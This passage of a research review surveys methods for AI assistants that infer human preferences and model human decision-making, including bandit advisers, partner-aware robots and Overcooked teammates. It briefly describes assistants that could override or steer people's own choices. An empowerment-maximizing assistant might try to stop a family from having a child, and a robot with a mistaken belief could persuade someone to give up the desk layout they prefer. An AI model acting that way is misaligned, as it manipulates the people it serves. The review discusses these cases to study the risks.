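The problem becomes harder if the AI has to infer both what a person wants and how they choose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns rewards into a policy and includes all of the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R). If someone always asks for desk layout A instead of B, there are at least two explanations:

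- They prefer A and ask for what they prefer.
- They prefer B and ask for the opposite of what they prefer.

Both explanations predict every request, so watching the person for longer would not show which is right. An AI that only had to predict the person could use either one. An AI that set up the desk without being asked would have to choose between them, and the wrong choice would give the person the layout they like less. The same problem arises for any behaviour, because reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner reverse it back leaves the policy unchanged.

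Choosing the simplest explanation does not rule out the reversed pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward, and reversing both adds very little to that program. Some of the simplest explanations are also empty, such as a person who wants nothing and asks for A out of habit. A realistic explanation has to be longer because it must specify the person's biases in detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that realistic explanations are longer but do not prove it, and the reversal problem does not depend on this claim.

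They conclude that an AI needs "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what people tend to want or about what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. People must share some of these, because they often agree about what someone else wants.

Evidence about how a person decides could also help. In one of the paper's examples, Alice has a strong poker hand, but Bob is betting confidently, and she stays in. She may have judged by her cards, in which case she expects to win and wants the money, or by Bob's confidence, in which case she expects to lose and wants to flatter him. An observer who could see her reasoning and tell what each step meant would know which explanation was right.

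### Learning the biases from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, accept the impossibility result and look for modest assumptions that avoid it. They assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They also assume either that the person is close to optimal or that the AI knows what the person wants in some of the tasks.

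Bandit researchers also rely on knowing the reward. They pay people for points, assume people want points, and attribute the rest of the behaviour to the learning rule. An AI partner could reuse that rule at the desk only if the person chose the same way when the reward was their own comfort. Parameters from different tasks agree poorly, which is a reason to doubt this.

Shah and colleagues tested their approach on 12 simulated people moving around grids. Six made no random errors. One of these planned optimally, and the other five had biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence. The remaining six were the same people with random errors added. A neural network learned from 8,000 demonstrations how each person planned, and used this to infer rewards. The score was the reward an optimal planner would earn by pursuing the inferred rewards, as a share of the maximum.

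The network averaged 89.5% when it knew the rewards in 7,000 of the demonstrations, and 86.4% when it knew none but started from near-optimal planning. The same kind of network averaged 79.7% when the researchers trained it to expect noisily optimal people and 67.0% when they trained it to expect perfect ones. With neither known rewards nor the near-optimal starting point, the average was only 2.6%, so most of the 86.4% depended on the assumption that people plan near-optimally.

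The network could only approximate planning, so the learned planner scored about 87% with the optimal person, compared with 98.1% for an exact planner that assumed optimal behaviour. The exact planner averaged 96% across the six people who made no random errors, five of whom were biased, but only 48% across the six who did make random errors. In this test, leaving randomness out of a hand-written model did far more harm than leaving out a bias.

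Allowing for randomness is not always enough. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a short-sighted person who walks to a nearby reward because they cannot see a much better one further away. An observer who assumes noisy optimality concludes that the nearby reward must be almost as good. In the paper's tests, wrongly assuming noisy optimality impaired inference far more than which irrationality the person had.

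### Whether small errors stay small

Some error in the model is unavoidable, and *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that even a small one can badly distort the inferred reward. The paper's example is a bandit with a continuous range of arms, which could be desk heights from 0 to 1. One number, θ, determines whether the person likes low or high desks. The observer's model misses only that people who like very low desks greatly overvalue a tiny range of heights at the top. When one of these people chooses from that range, the observer concludes that the person likes high desks. The model is still almost perfect, because the range is so narrow that these people hardly ever choose from it.

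Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely, because the error has to fall exactly where the data do. They also prove a reassuring result under a condition called strong log-concavity:

E[(θ̂ − θ*)²] ≤ (2/c) × D.

Here θ* is the true value, θ̂ is the inferred one, and D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's choice probabilities are from the person's. The constant c is a lower bound on how sharply the model's fit curves around its best value.

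With plenty of data, we can picture the model's misfit as a bowl with θ̂ at the bottom. The true value of θ lies at most D above the bottom, so if the bowl is steep, it must be close to θ̂. If a person picks the better of two arms 80% of the time, a model that predicts 90% has a D of 0.044, while one that predicts 85% has a D of 0.009. Halving the prediction error makes the bound about five times as tight. The steep-bowl condition can fail if an action becomes less attractive as θ rises and then more attractive again, which can happen even on a three-by-three grid.

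In simulations, the error in the inferred reward shrank as the error in the model of the person shrank. Some of the simulated people were short-sighted, some had false beliefs about how their actions worked, and some were half-trained players of a moon-landing game. Unlike a bandit player, the half-trained players did not learn while the observer watched, because their skill was fixed.

Hong and colleagues found the same pattern with a policy cloned from ten real players of the landing game. This is limited evidence about people, because the researchers moved their model step by step towards the cloned policy that had produced the data, so the model was certain to end up correct. The observer also had to infer only one number, the position of the landing pad.

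Later work is more pessimistic. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) set out to describe exactly which errors each standard model can tolerate. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, asked how large the resulting errors in the inferred reward can be. They object to squared distance because two reward functions with tiny values can be close and still rank all policies in opposite orders. Their measure runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 only if both functions rank all policies the same way.

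On this measure, the usual noisily optimal models come with no guarantee if the observed behaviour differs even slightly from what they predict. Suppose someone asks for layout A 50.1% of the time and layout B 49.9%. Swapping those figures reverses the inferred preference, which counts as the largest possible error. But unless their choices are very noisy, the person likes the two layouts almost equally and would lose little from the mistake.

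Errors about how a person values the future can be more serious. Suppose an offer gives 1,000 points now and takes away 1,111 at the next step. Someone who values a point at the next step at 90% of a point now is indifferent, because 0.90 × 1,111 is about 1,000. Someone who values it at 91% declines, because accepting would leave them about 11 points worse off. An observer who assumes 90% has to attribute the refusal to some other dislike worth 11 points, and if everything else in the task is worth about 1 point, that mistaken dislike outweighs all of it.

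Skalse and Abate prove that the standard models cannot guarantee an error below 0.5 if the assumed discount rate is even slightly wrong, or if the observer is wrong about how actions change the situation. A wrong inverse temperature is harmless on this measure, because it rescales all the inferred rewards equally. The results on discounting and the effects of actions apply to games with many states, but not to someone who already knows the arms of a bandit, because their choices do not change what comes next.

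The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they consider different cases. Skalse and Abate study what an observer can guarantee when the reward could be almost any function, and they accept that limiting the possible rewards might avoid some of the problems. Hong and colleagues study the average error when behaviour changes smoothly with the reward. A bandit with four payout rates is closer to the second case, so improving the model of the person should usually help, but it isn't guaranteed to.

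### Hedging between several models

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes two ways to make a model of behaviour more accurate: adding knowledge about people by hand, or learning the model from data. A designer who still isn't sure which model is right can give the AI several and let it update its belief in each model m during play:

P(m | choices) ∝ P(m) × P(choices | m).

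Suppose an AI is comparing two models of a person that are equally likely at first, and each choice the person makes is typically 1.2 times as probable under the right model. The probability it assigns to the right model then rises to 86% after ten choices and 99% after 25. In an assistive bandit, the robot can make this update without seeing the rewards, by averaging each model's predictions over the rewards the person might have received.

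Twenty-five choices are half of a 50-round game, so the robot has to help while it is still unsure which rule the person follows. Chan and colleagues did not test such a robot, but their results give a rough limit on what it could gain. Robots trained with the right one of the four learners gained 2.23 on average, compared with 1.29 for the epsilon-greedy robot. Identifying the person's rule would therefore add about 0.94 on average, minus whatever the robot loses while it is still finding out. The added gain would be 2.81 if the person uses win-stay-lose-shift, but only 0.27 if they use Thompson sampling.

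The robot's planning problem also grows because the person's rule becomes part of the hidden state. If none of the models is right, the robot can become confident in whichever wrong one predicts best, even though another might lead it to help the person more. If two explanations predict the same choices, as a preference and its reversal can when paired with opposite choice rules, updating on those choices never changes their relative probability.

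A designer who trains for the worst case doesn't have to decide how likely each model is. The designer chooses the robot whose lowest gain across a list of people is highest. For the four learners above, that is the epsilon-greedy robot, which gains at least 0.33. But a single person who is hard to help can determine the result. If the Gittins player joins the list, every robot in the table harms someone, and copying the person's suggestions becomes the safest policy. A robot trained directly for the worst case could do only slightly better, because the Gittins player has so little room to improve. Protecting that player means giving up most of the help the others could have had.

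### Helping without inferring rewards

An AI can also try to help without working out what the person wants. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), it tries to increase the person's empowerment, meaning their influence over what happens next. The measure is the mutual information I between the person's action and a later state, given the current state, summed over time with later steps counting less:

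Empowerment = E[Σ γᵗ I(action at t; later state | state at t)].

Suppose a person turns left or right equally often, but a box blocks the way so that they end up in the same room either way. Their turn then carries no information about which room they will end up in. If the AI moves the box so that each turn leads to a different room, the turn carries one bit. The AI can do this without knowing which room the person wants.

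The researchers tested this in the cooking game Overcooked, with a behaviour-cloned policy in place of a person:

| Kitchen | Empowerment | Inferring rewards | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 69.3 |
| Ring-shaped kitchen | 8.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Kitchen with unequal sides | 72.0 | 60.3 | 59.4 |

Empowerment scored highest in all three kitchens. However, the method that inferred rewards did much worse than random actions in one kitchen and only about as well as them in the other two, so outscoring it is weak evidence against inferring rewards in general. The experiments did not include real people.

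The paper also proves a link between empowerment and reward. If J is the person's average reward and β their inverse temperature, then

√Empowerment ≤ (β/e) × J,

where e is about 2.718. High empowerment therefore guarantees the person some reward. But the proof assumes that the person is noisily optimal, that their possible goals are spread evenly over all states, and that the AI looks far enough ahead. The method itself does not need a model of the person, but its guarantee does.

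Empowerment would add little in an assistive bandit. If the outcome that counts is which arm the robot pulls, a robot that copies every suggestion already gives the person full influence, but doesn't correct their mistakes in exploring. Empowerment uses mutual information, which measures only how closely the person's actions and the outcomes are linked. A robot that always chose B when the person asked for A, and A when they asked for B, could therefore score just as well as one that did what they asked.

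Keeping options open can also conflict with what someone wants. The paper gives the example of a family deciding to have a child, which leaves them fewer places to go on holiday. An assistant designed only to preserve their options might try to stop them.

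## Bandit experiments that paired algorithms with real people

The simulated people in the previous experiments followed one rule whatever the robot did. Real people can ignore an AI, learn to rely on it, or explore differently after watching it. Their freedom to do this depends on whether the AI only advises them, acts at the same time as them, or limits their options.

### When the AI advises and the person decides

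In *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Pandya, Huang and colleagues (2018) recruited 52 people online to play a bandit task with six slot machines and 30 pulls. Each pull gave 0 to 4 points. Everyone played alone and with each of four AI advisers, in an order that varied between people. In each round with an adviser, the player named the machine they wanted, saw the AI's suggestion, and could then pull any machine.

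None of the advisers had a model of the player. Two used UCB, which adds an uncertainty bonus of γ√(2 ln n / nᵢ) to the average payoff of machine i, where n is the number of the current pull and nᵢ is how often the player has pulled that machine. The standard version keeps γ at 1, while the "horizon-aware" version lowers it steadily from 1 on the first pull to 0 on the last, so that the adviser explores less near the end of the game. Suppose that on pull 15, machine A has averaged 2.5 points over seven pulls and machine B has averaged 2.1 over three. The standard adviser scores A at 3.38 and B at 3.44, so it ranks B higher. The horizon-aware adviser scores them at 2.95 and 2.79, so it ranks A higher.

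The other two advisers were epsilon-greedy. One suggested a random machine 10% of the time, and the other did so 90% of the time.

| Adviser | Adviser's regret alone | Players' trust in it | Players' average ranking (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-aware UCB | 22 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| Standard UCB | 23 | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.1-greedy | 36 | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.9-greedy | 40 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

An adviser's regret when playing alone was a poor guide to how much it helped people. People playing alone had an average regret of 23. They improved only with the horizon-aware adviser, and that team's regret was also lower than the adviser's own 22. The two UCB advisers were one point apart when playing alone, but their teams were six points apart. The 0.1-greedy adviser had 13 points more regret than standard UCB when each played alone, but its teams had about 2 points less than standard UCB's teams.

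Regret differed significantly across the four advisers, and teams with the horizon-aware or 0.1-greedy adviser did significantly better than teams with the 0.9-greedy one. The 2-point difference was not significant. Pandya and colleagues also call the six-point gap significant, but do not list it among their pairwise comparisons. They report no test of whether the best team beat the person or the adviser alone, so that result is based only on comparing averages.

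Players immediately switched to the machine an adviser suggested only about 4% of the time, or roughly once per game. To look for slower effects, the researchers counted how many pulls passed before a player chose a suggested machine. For comparison, they worked out what each adviser would have suggested to people playing alone. With the horizon-aware adviser, the delay fell from 5.4 pulls to less than 2. With the 0.1-greedy adviser, it stayed at about 2.5, since people soon chose what it would have suggested anyway. The horizon-aware adviser affected this delay significantly more than standard UCB or the 0.1-greedy adviser did.

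An AI that values a suggestion only by how likely the person is to take it immediately would therefore underestimate the suggestion's effect. But the 4% may be unusually low, because people who have just named a machine may not want to back down.

Delayed influence also creates a problem for the experiment. If one adviser changes how someone explores, the change may last into their next game, even if that game has a different adviser or none. Varying the order of the conditions spreads this effect across them but does not remove it.

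Pandya and colleagues also sorted the players into two groups by how evenly they spread their pulls when playing alone. They measured this by entropy, which is 0 for someone who uses one machine and log₂6 ≈ 2.58 for someone who uses all six equally. One group of 21 players tried nearly all the machines and then settled on one or two. The other 31 kept exploring at about the same rate, and their entropy levelled off at 2.4, equivalent to using about 5.3 machines equally.

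Players tended to do best with an adviser whose exploration over time resembled their own. In the group that settled, 57% got their best score with the horizon-aware adviser and 7% with the 0.1-greedy one. In the other group, the figures were 16% and 39%. The settling group's average regret with the horizon-aware adviser was only 16.

This is weaker evidence for matching advisers to people than it appears. The researchers formed the groups by hand from the same people's data, and the second group's average regret was about the same with both advisers. Those who did better with the 0.1-greedy adviser gained 13 points on average, while those who did better with the horizon-aware one gained 19. A builder would also need to know that a person's way of exploring stays the same over time, but most fitted measures of exploration are not very stable.

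### What people learn about their adviser

Someone who gets advice repeatedly learns about the adviser as well as the arms. *Disentangling the contribution of individual and social learning processes* distinguishes three reasons to follow advice: the person's own experience favours the suggested option, the adviser has been right before, or the person tends to comply with advice in general. An AI that sees only that someone followed its suggestion can't tell which reason applied. The choice is evidence about the arm in the first case, but in the third the AI would be treating its own suggestion as new evidence.

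A human model can include this second kind of learning. *The impact of phrasing on advice-taking under gain and loss frames* models a person who separately learns how often the advice is right and how often an option wins, then combines the two estimates using a weight. Suppose someone believes that an arm wins 40% of the time and that the adviser is right 80% of the time. If they average the two, they will value the suggested arm at 0.6. A few bad suggestions would lower that value even if their estimate of the arm's win rate stayed the same.

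People may also respond less if advice comes too often. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) measures the influence of advice on a numerical prediction as

(final prediction − first prediction) / (advice − first prediction).

Someone who first predicts 40, receives advice of 60 and settles on 50 has a score of 0.5. In a condition where advice came at random times, people who received it more often gave it less weight by this measure (correlation −0.29) and accepted it less often (−0.23). These correlations are modest, but they suggest that an adviser should save its suggestions for the rounds where they matter most.

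People could also pick up the adviser's habits. Wang and colleagues found that their language models settled on one arm and seldom tried the other again, and they suggest that such a model could lead the people it advises to commit too early. They did not test this with people, but they propose comparing a biased adviser with a randomised one. The results from the slot-machine game suggest looking at players' later choices as well as their immediate responses.

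### When both act at once

*Partner-Aware Algorithms in Decentralized Cooperative Bandit Teams* (Bıyık, Lalitha and colleagues, 2021) studied bandits with "coupled" rewards, which depend on what both players do, so a person cannot ignore a teammate as they could an adviser. The players choose at the same time and see each other's choices only afterwards. One of them may also fail to notice some rewards and mistake them for failures.

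In one of their simulations, four joint actions had the chances of reward shown below. Each joint action is like a slot machine in a grid, where the person picks the row and the robot picks the column.

| | Robot picks left | Robot picks right |
|---|---|---|
| Person picks top | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Person picks bottom | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Suppose the person has worked out that the top-left machine is best, while the robot has missed some rewards and still favours the bottom-right one. The person picks the top row and the robot picks the right column, so they play the top-right machine, which wins only 40% of the time. The top-left machine would have won 80% of the time and the bottom-right 60%. If their preferences were swapped, they would play the bottom-left machine, which wins only 20% of the time.

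A robot that applies UCB to all four machines can get stuck in this situation. It picks the column of the machine with the highest score, assuming the person will pick the matching row. In the researchers' version, a machine's score changes only when the pair play it. If the bottom-right machine has the highest score but the person stays in the top row, the pair never play that machine, so its score never falls and the robot keeps picking the right-hand column.

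The partner-aware robot first predicts the person's row from their last W choices, then picks the column with the highest UCB score in that row. If W is 5 and the person picked the top row in four of the last five rounds, the robot predicts top with probability 0.8 and bottom with probability 0.2. Once it has good estimates of the rewards, it will usually answer a predicted top with left and a predicted bottom with right. If the person picks top again, the pair win with probability

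0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72.

This rises to 0.8 once all five recent choices are top.

The player who notices more of the rewards acts as the leader, and the other follows. Only the follower predicts its partner's next move, because two players who both tried to match each other's last move could keep swapping sides. Bıyık and colleagues analyse a team in which the leader is a UCB program that makes each choice twice in a row, and the follower predicts that the leader will repeat its last choice. They prove that this team's regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. The follower's predictions are right at least half of the time, which is enough for the pair to explore each row properly.

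This guarantee is of little use for short games with people. For the grid above and a robot that notices half of the rewards, the bound is larger than the most the pair could lose until they have played about 11,000 rounds. The guarantee also depends on how the leader behaves. With a simulated leader that followed the knowledge gradient, which Zhang and Yu had found to resemble human choices, regret grew in proportion to time for every W the researchers tried.

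They then tested the robot with 58 people in a burger-making game. In each round, the person chose patty or cheese for the first layer, and the robot chose tomato or lettuce for the next. Each of the four possible burgers had a fixed chance of pleasing a customer. The person learned whether the customer was satisfied, but the robot detected only half of the satisfied customers. Five people worked with a real robot in the laboratory, and the rest played online.

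Each person made 20 burgers with the partner-aware robot and 20 with a robot that used ordinary UCB over all four burgers. Both robots had already made 20 burgers with a simulated partner, because differences between the robots would be hard to see while they were still trying all the options.

| Measure, per 20 burgers | Partner-aware robot | Ordinary UCB robot | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|
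| Regret | 2.7 | 3.6 | p < 0.005 |
| Satisfied customers | 13.5 | 12.7 | p < 0.05 |

The partner-aware robot cut regret by a quarter, but that amounted to less than one extra satisfied customer in 20. The survey showed a clearer difference between the robots. People were significantly more likely to say they could make the burger they wanted with the partner-aware robot, and less likely to say that it insisted on bad burgers or that they would do better alone. They also tended to find it easier to work with (p ≈ 0.07) and less annoying (p ≈ 0.05), though this evidence is weaker.

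The player's background mattered more than the robot's algorithm. The 19 AI researchers among the participants had an average regret of 1.8 with the partner-aware robot and 2.8 with the ordinary one. For the other 39 people, the figures were 3.1 and 4.1. The partner-aware robot reduced regret by 1.0 in both groups, but AI researchers with the ordinary robot still did slightly better than other people with the partner-aware one. A builder who tests a partner mainly on colleagues could therefore badly overestimate how well a typical team will do.

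In an online study of longer games, 24 people each played 50 games of 1,000 rounds on a two-by-two grid of slot machines, half of them with each algorithm. The AI detected only 40% of the wins. Regret was lower with the partner-aware AI for 23 of the 24 people, and significantly lower for 14 of them. Winnings averaged about 753 coins per game with the partner-aware AI and 709 with the other, a difference of 6%. Answers to all five survey questions also significantly favoured the partner-aware AI.

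However, these players usually finished a game within a minute, making more than 16 choices per second. They can't have thought about each choice separately. People who repeat the same choice that quickly are also unusually easy to predict from their recent actions, so the result may not carry over to slower, more deliberate work.

### When the AI narrows the options

Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, let the AI rule out some options and left the final choice to the person. They had 1,600 people each play ten rounds of a game in which a wildfire spreads across a 100-square map. At each step, the player put out one burning square while the fire could spread from the others. A neural network that the researchers had trained on the game scored every burning square, and players could choose only from the highest-scoring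 squares.

One parameter, ε, controls how much choice the player has. The system rescales the AI's scores so that the best option gets 1 and the worst gets 0, then keeps every option within ε of the best. If four squares score 1, 0.95, 0.7 and 0, setting ε to 0 leaves only the first, 0.1 leaves the first two, and 1 leaves all four. The researchers also add a little random noise to the scores, which makes the average result change smoothly as ε changes.

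This smoothness helps in finding the best ε without testing every value thoroughly. The search method treats the values of ε as the arms of a bandit and each game as one pull. It splits the range in half, tests the middle of each half, and drops any part that does clearly worse. It then splits what is left and tests it with more games. In simulations using the study's data, this method came closer to the best ε than spreading the same number of games evenly over the range.

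With the best settings, at an ε of about 0.1, players did 29.65% better than people who chose freely and 2.31% better than the AI alone. The researchers report both differences as significant (p = 0.01). The game's reward is minus the number of squares that catch fire, so these percentages appear to be reductions in damage. If people alone lost 40 squares, the AI alone would lose about 28.8 and the team about 28.1.

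On that reading, the AI alone would achieve about 94% of the improvement over unaided people. The last 2.31% is more interesting because it suggests that people could choose better than the AI among options it scored almost equally. The researchers found the best ε using the same games they used to measure its benefit, which tends to make that setting look slightly better than it is. But their test pooled several neighbouring settings, so one lucky value is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

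This approach does not require people to judge when to trust the AI, which is its main advantage over advice. However, a person who sees a good option outside the permitted set cannot choose it. The study also used only one game, and its AI had finished learning, so it does not show how well narrowing the options would work while the AI is still learning which are good. In a bandit task, if the AI ruled out a good arm after a few unlucky pulls, the person could not try that arm and discover the mistake.

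### How help changes what the person learns

An AI can improve people's choices while they use it but leave them no better, or even worse, at choosing alone afterwards. The evidence comes from tasks other than bandits. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes a reading task with 168 people. Those who had worked with an AI solved 76% of the last three problems after losing access to it, compared with 89% for people who had never had it. The group that lost access also skipped more problems.

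*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) found that AI help in a board game neither harmed nor reliably improved people's later unassisted play on average. People with AI help finished with 27.26 of the 64 discs, compared with 21.52 for people without it. Their advantage was no longer reliable once they played alone, yet they still rated their own success higher than the others did. Among the people who had help, those who scored higher with the AI tended to score lower without it (a correlation of −0.307). Relying on the AI may have kept them from learning, or weaker players may have relied on it more from the start.

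*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) notes that help can be beneficial when it supports understanding instead of letting people bypass the task. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* describes an AI that chooses a type of support for each decision and is rewarded both for the person's immediate accuracy and for what they later learn about the subject.

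An AI that controls what a person sees may need to explore on their behalf. *Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features* (Guan, Raman and Fang, 2026) models an AI that decides which test results a doctor sees. The doctor learns how much a test matters only by seeing its results. If a result is missing, the doctor estimates it from the results they have.

Suppose the doctor must predict x₁ + x₂, the sum of two test results on the same scale with a correlation of 0.8. The doctor starts by giving both tests a weight of zero, and the AI can show only one test per patient. If it always shows the first, the doctor learns the right weight for x₁ but never learns that x₂ matters, so they predict x₁. The best prediction from the first test alone would be x₁ + 0.8x₁ = 1.8x₁. If the tests were uncorrelated, the best prediction from the first test alone would be x₁, so never learning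 the second test's weight would not make the doctor's predictions worse.

In this example, alternating between the tests is better than always showing one if their correlation is above

√[(1 − δ)/(1 − δ/α²)],

where δ is how much each round counts relative to the one before, and the doctor's error about a test's weight shrinks by a factor of α each time they see that test. With δ = 0.99 and α = 1.05, the threshold is 0.31. Guan and colleagues prove that, more generally, the best policy varies the tests at first and eventually settles on a fixed set, unless several sets are equally good. In their simulations, the best policy that never varied the tests achieved 93% of the optimal performance at a correlation of 0.5, but only 53% at 0.99.

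The robots that Chan and colleagues trained similarly showed the simulated person every arm before relying on their judgement. Neither study tested this on people. The proofs by Guan and colleagues also assume that the AI knows how the person learns, although moderate errors in that knowledge did little harm in their simulations.

Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, tested a teaching robot on people. Participants steered a robot arm with finger gestures, but the arm drifted to one side, so they had to learn to compensate. The researchers trained a neural network on the first attempts of 12 people to predict how someone's beliefs about the arm change with experience. They could not observe those beliefs, so they assumed that people chose the best movements for what they believed at the time, with some random error.

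The robot then used this network to plan how to correct people's beliefs while interfering as little as possible. The arm's movement was an equal mix of the person's command and the robot's. Early on, the robot exaggerated the drift, which made it easier for people to notice and correct.

Ten other people each tried the arm with and without this teaching, with the drift in a different direction each time. Their commands were significantly closer to optimal with the teaching robot (p = 0.001), but they did not feel that they controlled the arm better (p = 0.689) or understood it better (p = 0.299). The sample was small, all participants had technical backgrounds, and each attempt lasted about a minute. The robot was still intervening during the measurements, so the study does not show whether people kept the skill after it stopped.

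A robot that can predict how people learn may also change what they want. In one simulation by Tian and colleagues, a person wanted to put an object in one of three trays without noticing that only one had room. The robot's goal was to complete the task with little intervention and did not include teaching, but the robot pushed harder at the start. This changed the person's mind about the tray, so the robot had less to do later. The strategy is helpful if the robot is right about the trays. At the desk, a robot that had wrongly decided someone would like layout B could use it to persuade them to give up A.

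### What a builder should measure

A test of an AI partner should compare the team with the person alone and with the AI alone on the same tasks. The burger and casino studies compared two robots, so they show which was the better partner but not whether people did better with a robot than alone. The casino players thought, on average, that they would have earned more alone. This is plausible because a lone player has nobody to coordinate with. A condition in which one person picked both the row and the column would have tested it.

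It is also useful to compare an algorithm's advice with simpler forms of help. *Improving Human Sequential Decision-Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an experiment that gave some people tips from an algorithm and others no tips, tips from people, or tips from a simple comparison of human and optimal play. Without these comparisons, a builder can't tell whether the algorithm's advice was good or whether any advice would have helped.

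A team that learns and one that doesn't can have the same total regret. Suppose one team loses 10 points in its first 10 rounds and nothing after that, while another loses a third of a point in every round. Both have a regret of 10 after 30 rounds, but after 300 rounds the first still has 10 and the second has 100. Reporting regret separately for early and late rounds would show the difference in the 30-round game.

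To measure immediate influence, the builder can ask for the person's choice before showing the AI's. Asking may itself make people stick to their first answer, so it helps to skip the question for some participants. To measure delayed influence, the builder can withhold the AI's advice in randomly chosen rounds and check whether people who have seen more of it choose differently in those rounds. A final game with new arms and no AI would show what people learned. Giving each person only one adviser prevents one adviser's influence from carrying over into the next test, but it requires more participants.

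Participants' ratings often disagree with these results. Tian and colleagues' participants improved without noticing, while the board-game players felt more successful but did not reliably play better. In the slot-machine game, people rated the horizon-aware adviser 4.7 for "I followed the agent's advice", the highest of the four advisers, although they almost never switched to a suggestion immediately. They may have been describing its slower effect on their choices. Ratings are poor evidence of how much a partner helped, but they may show whether people will keep working with it.

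## Training a teammate against a model of human play

In a task with many states, such as cooking together, an AI teammate has to anticipate long sequences of human actions, and researchers rarely have a hand-written rule that predicts them. The usual recipe has four steps:

1. Record people doing the task.
2. Train a human model to predict each person's next action from the current state, usually by behaviour cloning.
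3. Put the model in the simulator in the person's place.
4. Train the AI by reinforcement learning to earn as much reward as it can beside the model.

With the model in the simulator, the two-player problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process. If the model takes action h in state s with probability π(h | s), the AI's own action a leads to a new state s′ with probability

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ π(h | s) P(s′ | s, a, h), summed over the person's possible actions h.

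Suppose an AI cook wants to enter a narrow passage, and the human model predicts that its partner will step aside 70% of the time. The AI can treat this as randomness in the environment, where moving forward works 70% of the time. A policy that earns the most reward under these probabilities is a best response to the human model. It is the best partner for a real person only if that person behaves like the model.

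### The Overcooked kitchen

In 2019, Carroll and colleagues tested this recipe in their simplified version of Overcooked. Two cooks move around a small grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and serve it, which earns the team 20 points. At each step a cook can move in one of four directions, wait, or interact with whatever is in front of them. The five kitchens pose different problems:

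| Kitchen | Main difficulty | Human games kept |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | The cooks easily collide | 16 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each cook is better placed for different jobs | 17 |
| Coordination Ring | The cooks must get past each other on a loop | 16 |
| Forced Coordination | Neither cook can serve a soup alone | 12 |
| Counter Circuit | Passing onions over the counter is better than carrying them round | 15 |

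Pairs of online workers played these games, each about 1,200 steps long. The researchers dropped unfinished games and those that scored less than roughly what one person could manage alone. They split each kitchen's games in half and cloned a human model from each half. The AI trained with one model, and the researchers kept the other, the proxy human, for testing.

Each clone had only six to nine games to learn from, so the researchers gave it 64 hand-picked features, such as the distance to the nearest onion, instead of the full state. The clones still sometimes got stuck, for example by walking into each other over and over, so the researchers made them take a random action after three steps in the same place. Most clones paired with copies of themselves then scored about as well as an average person in the first three kitchens, but the clones did much worse in the last two.

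An AI that trained with a competent clone from the start often learned to let the clone do all the work. The researchers therefore began with self-play in every kitchen except Forced Coordination, pairing the AI with a copy of itself and gradually replacing that copy with the clone.

Agents trained only by self-play scored very well when paired with copies of themselves. When paired with the proxy human, they struggled to match even a behaviour-cloned agent playing in the same role. Agents trained with the human model did much better with the proxy, though not as well as agents trained with the proxy itself. In the Asymmetric Advantages layout, for instance, the self-play agents used only the top pot and waited for their partner to serve soup from it while the partner was busy filling the bottom one. The agents trained with the human model used both pots.

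The researchers also tried a planner, which searches for the best sequence of actions instead of learning a policy. It needed so much computation that they could test it in only two kitchens. The planner did well when it had an exact model of the proxy human. The other clone, trained on a different half of the same data, differed enough from the proxy to cause failures. When the planner used that clone as its model, it often got stuck in a loop with the proxy for the rest of the game and earned little or nothing. Both partners always chose their most probable or best action, so nothing broke the loop once the proxy had done something the planner did not expect.

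The main pattern was weaker with real people. Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 people online and gave each of them one type of AI partner in all five kitchens. In three kitchens, the agent trained with the human model beat both types trained without human data, and in the other two it roughly matched the better one. Overall, it scored significantly higher than the self-play agent (p = 0.01). The researchers had excluded 41 games, including many in which people got in the AI's way or just watched it, apparently to see how it would react. With the uncooperative games included, the advantage over self-play was no longer quite significant (p = 0.06).

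One likely reason for the smaller gap is that people adapt, which the proxy could not do. In Cramped Room, the self-play agent kept to one route to the serving hatch even when someone was in the way, and people learned to move out of its way. The clone didn't learn during a game either, so the agent trained with it never practised with a partner who adapts.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from knowing about people. Carroll and colleagues considered whether clones help only because they behave more erratically than self-play agents and so expose the AI to more situations. They thought this unlikely, partly because their planner could handle any state and still did badly with an unexpected partner.

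Later results make this explanation more plausible. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten self-play agents in each of the five kitchens and paired them with one another. In Counter Circuit, agents scored an average of 163 with a copy of themselves but only 59 with a different agent. The researchers then trained new agents, also by self-play, but started each game from a situation that had come up when different agents played together. The average score with a different agent rose to 140 in Counter Circuit, and from 138 to 193 in Forced Coordination, where it was almost as high as with a copy.

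All of these pairs were AI agents, so the experiment does not show how much human data adds when the partner is a person. Its results do establish that comparison with plain self-play is not enough to measure what a human model contributes. Researchers should also compare training with a human model to training that covers more situations without using human data.

### Starting from competent play

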